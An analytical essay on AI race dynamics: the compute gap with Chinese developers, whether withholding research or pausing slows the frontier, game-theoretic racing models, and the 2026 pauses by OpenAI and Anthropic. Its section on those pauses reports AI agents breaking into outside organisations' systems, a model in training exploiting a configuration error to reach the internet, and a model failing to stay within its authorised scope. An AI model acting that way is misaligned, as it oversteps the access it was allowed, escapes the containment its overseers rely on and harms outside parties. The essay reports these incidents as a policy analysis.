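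DeepSeek's papers are more specific about the effects of the compute shortage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", and DeepSeek promised more pre-training. By Epoch AI's estimates, the later V4 Pro used about 2.3 times as much training compute. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro had significantly narrowed the knowledge gap with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but still trailed it. DeepSeek had also changed its methods, so the extra compute may not explain all of the improvement.

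Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, had told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next generation. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. If compute for experiments limits the search for new methods, a shortage would hurt a developer trying to lead most by restricting its research.

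DeepSeek also had trouble serving customers. It priced V4 Pro at up to 12 times as much as the smaller version, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", ARY News reports. DeepSeek warned that the service would be slow until Huawei's new chips shipped in quantity in the second half of 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Yet within a month it made a 75% price cut permanent. The shortage may have eased, or DeepSeek may have preferred thin margins to losing customers to Moonshot and Zhipu AI.

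### Chips and answers from elsewhere

The export controls are an imperfect test of progress with less compute, because Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips before each ban and smugglers have supplied more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that China would need to close much of the national compute gap.

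For a single developer, though, 100,000 chips would be a large supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A Chinese company that had obtained all the smuggled chips would have had up to a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. They have not proved it, but DeepSeek did not name the chips it used for V4, as it had for V3.

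Chinese companies can legally rent American chips in other countries' data centres through cloud services. King estimates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, 60% more compute shortens a lag by about two months. King does not know how much Chinese companies rent, and the estimates of Chinese-owned compute exclude rented capacity.

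Distillation is the most important confounder for the argument about research, because it lets a developer benefit from a rival's compute without learning the rival's methods. It could explain a lag shorter than perfect copying allows. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations claims that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but he shows no calculation. Kimi K3's uneven results provide a little indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is weak at hacking. That would make sense if Moonshot had distilled Claude, since Anthropic restricted its best hacking models. But American developers may simply have put more work into hacking, and Kimi K3 still beat every earlier open-weight model on the same tests.

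The shortage may also have changed DeepSeek's methods. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. A company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to work on this. DeepSeek published the design, so American developers, who have far more chips, can use it too.

### Following and leading

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, by Epoch AI's measure. Chinese developers have therefore shown that they can reach a level of ability with less compute after another developer has reached it and, in many cases, sold access to a model at that level. They have not shown that they could have reached it first. A leader uses compute on ideas that fail, and a follower can skip many of those experiments even if nobody publishes the results.

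The lag is also measured only against models that outsiders can test, so a Chinese model that matched the best public model could still be behind the one that a leading developer's own researchers were using.

McGuire believes that American controls helped create the current lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. On the assumptions used here, that would be hard to do with chip controls alone. A two-year lag between developers with equally good methods would require a 225-fold gap in compute (15²), about ten times the largest estimate of the gap between the two countries. A smaller gap would be enough if the frontier advanced more slowly, or if the United States also stopped distillation and the spread of methods. McGuire also wants to restrict access to American models, but Chinese developers would still have their own research and everything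 that American researchers publish.

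## Does withholding research slow the race?

If chip controls alone cannot keep followers far behind, developers could also stop publishing the methods that followers copy. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up capabilities progress. By 2024 the company was citing competition as its reason.

The two reasons for withholding research call for different policies. A company that feared only its competitors would hide its methods and advertise its results, while one that feared speeding up the whole field would also withhold impressive results. In 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model most of its customers could not use. The company seems to hide methods much more than results, though it may have published the Mythos results to warn people about the model's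 hacking ability.

### The case for secrecy

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what happens when developers release their code promptly and publish freely about their algorithms and ideas. Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. He worried more that it would narrow the gaps between competitors, because developers with the same algorithms differ only in their compute and data.

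A leader with close competitors cannot pause for long without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer two months ahead would lose its lead by doing that work. With more rivals close behind, it is more likely that at least one would skip the work. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors with a similar result, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

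Close competition also makes it hard to accept a safety measure that reduces a system's performance. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the calculations for Chinese developers, a developer needs a lead of ln h ÷ ln 15 years to adopt a measure that makes its system h times less efficient and still stay in front. A measure that halves efficiency requires a lead of three months. Bostrom's example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower would require 20 months, which is longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models since 2023.

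Secrecy can also reduce the number of contenders, because a small group has to find every idea for itself. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, a system needs five key ideas, and each researcher has about a 1% chance per year of finding each one. In five years, a group of 100 researchers has a 97% chance of finding all five, while a group of 10 has less than a 1% chance. If four of the ideas are public, the small group's chance rises to 39%.

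*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues for going slowly because safety researchers learn by studying existing models, and hurried development gives them less time at each level of capability before the next one arrives. Secrecy gives them more time only if it delays the frontier, not just the followers.

### How much time a secret buys

Suppose a developer discovers a method that cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third. The Chinchilla scaling law was worth about that much for a model at GPT-3's level. A rival without the method can still reach the same level by using three times as much compute. If its compute grows fivefold a year, that takes

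ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months

The rival may discover the method on its own before then. Ben Cottier's central estimate was that another developer would have taken six months to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If the central estimate applies here, the delay would be at most six months. The delay would be one month at the low end of his interval and eight months at the high end.

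Most disclosures are worth much less. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's published settings saved 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. Without them, a rival would need 1 ÷ 0.92 = 1.087 times as much compute, an increase that takes about 19 days if compute grows fivefold a year.

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the rival's other methods stand still. If those methods also become three times as efficient each year, the rival's effective compute grows 15-fold and it makes up the shortfall faster:

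| What the developer withholds | Delay if only the rival's compute grows (5-fold a year) | Delay if its methods also improve (15-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A method that cuts compute threefold | 8 months, or 6 with rediscovery | 5 months |
| Details that save 8% of compute | 19 days | 11 days |

The delay is also temporary. Suppose the secret lasts from January to July and only the rival's compute grows. A model the rival would have built at the start of January arrives six months late, one due at the start of May arrives two months late, and one due in August arrives on time. This example leaves out indirect losses, such as other methods the rival might have found using the secret one, or money it might have earned from a better product.

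Bostrom also argues that early openness does little harm if dangerous systems are still far off, because whatever a developer publishes today will probably have spread by the time they arrive. On the figures above, a method that gives a threefold gain would be worth hiding mainly if its inventor found it within about six months before dangerous systems arrive. But nobody knows when that will be, and a developer that is used to publishing may find it hard to stop.

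How long a secret lasts depends heavily on the least secretive rival. Suppose four rivals each have a constant chance of rediscovering a withheld method, and each would take 24 months on average. The first to succeed will take 6 months on average. If that rival publishes the method, as DeepSeek did with R1, the others get it too. If it keeps quiet, the other three still have to rediscover the method themselves. One developer's secrecy therefore achieves much more when its rivals are also secretive.

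### Why the leader keeps its pace

When Alder stopped publishing in the first example, only Birch fell behind, because Alder could still use its own discoveries and had learned nothing from others. Withholding research slows progress at the frontier only if the leaders stop learning from one another.

Suppose that Alder has a rival of equal size, Cedar. Together they make methods three times as efficient each year, with each contributing half of the improvement, and each company's compute grows fivefold a year. If they share everything, each company's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If neither learns anything from the other, it grows only 8.7-fold (5 × √3), and the progress they would have made in a year with sharing takes 15 months (ln 15 ÷ ln 8.7 = 1.25 years). If each company would have found three-quarters of the improvements by itself, the same progress takes 13 months.

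Complete secrecy between leaders might therefore slow the frontier by 10–20%. Even this estimate is probably too high, because leaders would still learn from each other's products, hire each other's staff, and use research from universities and from developers that keep publishing.

Secrecy could even speed the leaders up. Companies invest in research partly because they expect to profit from keeping the results to themselves. Bostrom noted that a rule forcing them to publish might therefore reduce their spending, though it would also save them from duplicating each other's work. He thought such a rule could either speed up or slow down progress, whereas a single developer that chose to be more open would plausibly speed it up. By the same reasoning, a general turn towards secrecy would deprive the leaders of some shared knowledge but give them more reason to invest, so its net effect is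 unclear.

Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to the most talented young researchers. A company that forbids publication may have to pay more for the same people or lose them to a rival.

### The case against secrecy

Apart from rediscovery, the main objections to secrecy are that outsiders cannot check whether a system is safe, that a few companies gain too much power, and that rivals overreact to what they cannot see.

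Bostrom suspects that secrecy hinders safety work more than capability work, although it keeps outside experts from contributing to either. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can deceive themselves about safety more easily. Outsiders may also care more than developers about the public interest.

This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine developers' work, but they may need only access, which developers can grant without publishing. A developer can show its unreleased models and methods to a few evaluators under a duty of confidentiality. Some information might leak, but much less than a paper would reveal.

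The concern about power is harder to answer. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were right to fear letting a few developers create very advanced AI and decide its values. If secrecy gives a leader more time to be careful by leaving fewer contenders, it also gives the leader more power, and the leader may not use the time carefully. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, and adds that a developer that reserves the right to stop publishing later cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

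Delay also has drawbacks. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so Bostrom thinks people who give priority to those alive today have a reason to want faster progress if advanced AI would save lives. He finds the case for speed much weaker for anyone who gives future generations equal weight.

Secrecy also leaves rivals guessing how far ahead a developer is, and they may guess too high. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Secrecy was only partly responsible for the overestimate, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also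 boasted about missiles that did not exist.

Openness can provoke rivals too. The American government gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. It then sped up the programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without prompting its rivals to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they cannot show whether secrecy or openness provokes rivals more often.

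### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competitors would give up in order to win. Their model has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and four other quantities:

- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- **μ** determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
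- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore

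U = s × P(it wins) + (1 − e) × the sum, over the other teams, of each one's s × P(that team wins)

Giving up all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, while capabilities can differ by as much as μ. So when μ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

The simplest case to follow is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is Δ ahead of the second team and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. If it does so, its payoff is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can ignore the threat as long as

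s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. With the highest enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the leader publishes a method that reduces its lead to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. This is the formal version of Bostrom's worry about openness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

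| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In this table, the risk never falls when teams know more about capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, a strong leader also takes risks if the second team is close behind. With lower enmity and a low μ, though, teams that know only their own capability can be more dangerous than teams that know everyone's.

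Reducing enmity makes the risk much lower. When two teams know each other's capabilities and μ = 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their model of two competing states, a state with capability x and safety s has performance k = x − s, and state 1 beats state 2 with probability

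P = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If state 1 is 0.1 ahead, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 99% of the time when m is 50.

Whether secrecy or openness about capabilities is safer can depend on how much luck affects who wins the race. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and abandon their precautions. When small leads are decisive, the second reaction makes openness more dangerous than secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens once m, which rises as leads become more decisive, passes about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. At lower values, openness is safer because a state gains little by giving up safety.

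Whether lengthening a follower's lag reduces risk also depends on how hostile the competitors are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Withholding research might therefore make competition between two American companies safer, but competition between hostile governments more dangerous.

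In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each team chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other, and find a stronger case for openness about capabilities. A firm may agree to go slowly if it expects that breaking the agreement would make its rival start racing immediately. But if capabilities stay hidden until a model is released, a firm can cheat undetected until then. For example, if the safe pace is half of full speed and firms hide their progress for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

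Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain a slow pace only if hiding lasts no longer than a certain period. If the risk is low enough, they cannot sustain a slow pace however open they are, and if it is high enough, they can do so despite hiding. At intermediate levels, outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models could make restraint easier.

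### Where the models fit badly

None of these models describes publication directly. *Racing to the Precipice* assigns each team's capability independently at random, whereas a published paper raises several developers' capabilities at once. The models can show what happens if a lead shrinks or another team joins, but not how much a given paper would shrink the lead, which has to come from estimates like the ones above.

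The assumption of a single winner does not fit current developers well. Several sell models at the same time, a follower can overtake the leader later, and every release carries its own risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race in which the loser's precautions affect safety as well as the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but provides only part of the safety, so it has less reason to be careful. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum and both states' precautions count equally, each chooses at most half as much safety as the formula gives when only the winner's precautions count. A race among today's developers could therefore be riskier than one with a single winner.

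The assumption of uniform enmity, that every competitor minds losing equally, is also unrealistic. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it, so it gains something if Claude succeeds. Bostrom suggested that rivals own stakes in each other to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Other rivals have no such stake, and governments may have much stronger reasons to mind losing.

Developers know more about each other than the private-information case assumes, but less than the public-information case does. They can test a rival's product on the day it comes out, but cannot see its unreleased models. How decisive a small lead would be is also disputed. If developers keep overtaking one another, m is low and sharing information about capabilities does less harm. If a self-improving system could make a small lead permanent, m is high and the more pessimistic results apply.

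Finally, safety is purely a handicap in these models, but some safety work helps a developer compete because customers also want reliable products. The assumption is more accurate for precautions that customers do not notice, such as months of extra testing for rare but catastrophic failures.

### What is worth withholding?

The case for withholding research is strongest for methods, particularly the many small improvements that rivals cannot infer from a product. The public loses little from keeping these methods secret if evaluators can inspect them. Secrecy may delay followers by several months, but it delays the frontier much less. It gives a developer more time for safety only if the developer uses the extra lead for safety work; otherwise it only strengthens the developer's position.

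Test results are different because they show what a model can do without revealing how to build it. Governments and safety researchers need this information to prepare. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities helps society plan but could intensify the race. Developers can reduce this tradeoff by giving full results to evaluators and governments first. Hiding the results from everyone seems hard to justify, especially if developers hope to agree on a slower pace, because they would need to know whether the others were keeping to it.

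Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. This exception can matter, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Still, companies have less reason to hide safety research, since it usually has little effect on who wins the race.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, would take an average of 12 and 36 months respectively to make the same discovery, and each company's monthly chance of success stays constant. Alder then has a 75% chance of being first, and the first discovery comes after 9 months on average. If sharing research makes both companies twice as fast, the average falls to 4.5 months and Alder's chance stays at 75%, so Alder has little to lose by sharing. If sharing instead brings both companies to an average of 9 months, the first discovery still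 comes after 4.5 months on average, but Alder's chance falls to 50%, so Alder would prefer secrecy. Safety research usually resembles the first case, and methods for building better models often resemble the second.

Knowing that something works may help rivals more than knowing the method. Suppose a rival is considering ten approaches, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. On average, it will succeed after 11 months. If a product narrows the options to three, the average falls to 4 months. A paper that identifies the right one reduces it to 2. In this example, the product saves the rival seven months and the paper saves only two more.

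OpenAI's experience with o1 fits this pattern. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but every user could still see what the model could do. Hiding that would have required keeping o1 off the market and giving up the revenue. However, DeepSeek had already been working on similar methods, so the demonstration may have saved it less time than the example suggests.

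## Does one developer's restraint at the frontier slow the others?

Keeping a strong model off the market, or delaying the next training run, deprives rivals of more than withholding a paper does, but the developer also gives up far more. People disagree about whether this kind of restraint works mainly because they disagree about how rivals would respond.

### How rivals might respond

Pessimists expect that if one developer holds back, its rivals will carry on and customers will move to the best model available, followed by staff, investment and chips. Anthropic has reason to worry, because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Customers can also switch quickly. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, open-weight models handled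 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of spending there, so much of the switching probably involved cheap work.

Optimists think rivals hurry partly because the leader does. A leader that slows down puts less pressure on them and gives them no new demonstration to copy. In the race experiment described earlier, players who were behind took more risks, so followers might become more careful as the gap shrinks.

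Rivals may also adopt the leader's precautions, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account. It is also easier for rivals to copy a practice that helps them hire than a pause that loses them sales.

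The length of the leader's lead matters too. Suppose Birch would reach each level of capability L months after Alder, whatever Alder does. If Alder pauses for P months, the frontier moves back by

delay = P or L, whichever is smaller

If Alder is three months ahead of Birch, a six-week pause by Alder delays the frontier by six weeks and halves Alder's lead. A 12-month pause delays the frontier by only three months, because Birch then takes the lead.

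The answer changes if Birch responds to the pause. If Birch cannot tell which approach to pursue until Alder releases a model, a 12-month pause could delay both companies for much of the year. If Birch instead sees a chance to win, raises more money and hires Alder's staff, the delay could be shorter than three months.

Pessimists must assume that leads are short and that rivals can advance without the leader, while optimists must assume that rivals depend on the leader's demonstrations or relax when it slows down. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, and rivals don't change their pace in response, one American developer can delay the frontier by only a few months, however long it stops.

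### Anthropic's record

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google declared its "code red" within weeks. Anthropic's decision therefore delayed the first public demonstration of such a chatbot by several months at most. Anthropic later offered Claude to selected users, then opened it to the general public with Claude 2 in July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

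In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Several people who had discussed the company's plans with Amodei in earlier years objected. They had understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but let other companies release the best ones first.

Anthropic's published position was vaguer. It said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Some commentators saw no contradiction between the alleged promise and what the company told investors, because Anthropic could get far ahead in private without selling its best model. Others doubted that anyone raising billions of dollars would promise never to sell a product clearly better than its main competitor's. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because it concerns private conversations, but it shows that some people trusted Anthropic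 partly because they expected it to hold back.

Anthropic defends building advanced models by saying it needs them to do useful safety research and to influence everyone else. Amodei argues that with a careful developer at the frontier, the total risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

Critics think Anthropic's participation encourages others to race. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who said that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic draws others into better safety practices but says it also draws them into racing towards superintelligence, and he thinks the practices fall too far short to justify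 the racing. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can improve others' practices from second place. Amodei replies that a company in second place has less influence.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first.

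On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to delay dangerous models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists what replaced it: a roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and some safeguards that Anthropic now only recommends for the industry. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only if the company had a significant lead.

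Critics point to the $30 billion that Anthropic raised that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* suggests in its title that the company dropped promises that were too expensive to keep. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show that investors asked for the change.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable but incomplete. A developer with no lead does not delay the frontier by stopping, as the formula above implies. However, the old promise could also have set an example for rivals, who have less reason to copy it now that the company has withdrawn it. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because they cannot compare the companies' unreleased models.

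In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability in April, the month Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview. If the two models were close enough to be substitutes, Anthropic's restraint kept that level of ability off the open market for only about two of the four months that it withheld Mythos.

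### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies paused parts of their training that summer and announced longer or broader pauses later in the year.

The table lists these pauses alongside rivals' releases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Axios and Reuters are the sources for the summer pauses and for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI decided not to release Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the dates of Anthropic's autumn releases, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives the dates of Google's.

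| Period (2026) | Pause or delay | Rivals' releases |
|---|---|---|
| July | – | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3; Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (24 July) |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August); Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| Disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
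| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| Reported on 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Google's first Gemini 4 models (from mid-October); Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model | Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

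In September, OpenAI paused frontier AI training after a model being trained exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so outsiders could have believed for three weeks that the pause was continuing.

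No rival visibly slowed down. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But developers had trained most of these models well before the pauses. The table shows that rivals did not hold back finished products in response, but not whether they changed the pace of research or of training runs for later models.

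Such short pauses would be hard to detect even with perfect records of every release. Epoch AI's capability index rises by 14 points a year, or about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. When Epoch AI changed only its rule for deciding when a follower had caught up, the measured lag of open-weight models went from four months to six. A rival that slowed by a tenth for six weeks would lose about four days, far too little to detect.

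It is also hard to tell what caused the summer pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw them as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier developers that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed within hours of its publication in July. But both companies had also just discovered that their agents had attacked outsiders, so each may have paused because of its own accident rather than because of the letter or the other company's pause.

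### How much did the pauses cost?

Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It also paused new general releases until it could detect misuse better.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If that estimate is right, losing six weeks now would mean losing about as much progress on those tasks as the company made in 12 weeks a year earlier.

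Anthropic will not lose all of that progress, though, because smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other employees, a few per cent of a staff of about 5,300. If these transfers are permanent, they could slow capabilities work for longer than the delay.

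Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October gives some independent reason to believe that a delay happened, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble. In it, the company had already told investors that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month", so the November announcement was partly old news.

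Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay. OpenAI said its own September pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### From acting alone to acting together

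In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Fudan University's analysis of the report notes that Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory alone would accomplish much less. Tech Trenches called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei divided the task into three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, would need the whole industry and some government help. The third would need agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

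Competitors mostly welcomed the proposal. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the proposal's supporters. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If only releases slow down, developers can still use their unreleased models to build better ones.

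Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Anthropic's example spread quickly where it was easy to follow. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators almost at once. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, recommended similar steps. No rival has publicly matched Anthropic's pretraining delay.

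Anthropic also warned investors in its S-1 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" and let less cautious rivals get ahead. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals do but thinks the rest of the plan works only if the whole industry takes part. It also expects to lose to rivals if it does not "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. Companies have legal reasons to describe every danger in such a filing, so the filing may overstate the risks. Still, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School objecting that Anthropic wants investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

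### Why a joint slowdown could achieve more

By the same formula, coordination allows a longer delay. The limit for a developer pausing alone is its lead over its nearest rival, but if all the American developers pause together, the limit is their lead over the best developer outside the agreement. On Amodei's figures, this raises the possible delay from a few months to between 6 and 12 months. An agreement that included China could allow an even longer delay. Amodei's support for chip controls fits this reasoning, because a larger American lead would allow a longer American slowdown.

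Coordination also changes each developer's incentives. A company that slows down with its rivals keeps its competitive position and most of its customers, and its staff have no faster rival to leave for. This matters especially for companies that must pay for compute whether or not they train on it.

The waiting period that Amodei proposes is a good example. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Over six generations, the waits would add up as follows:

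- Anthropic's rule: 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months
- Amodei's proposed law: 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months

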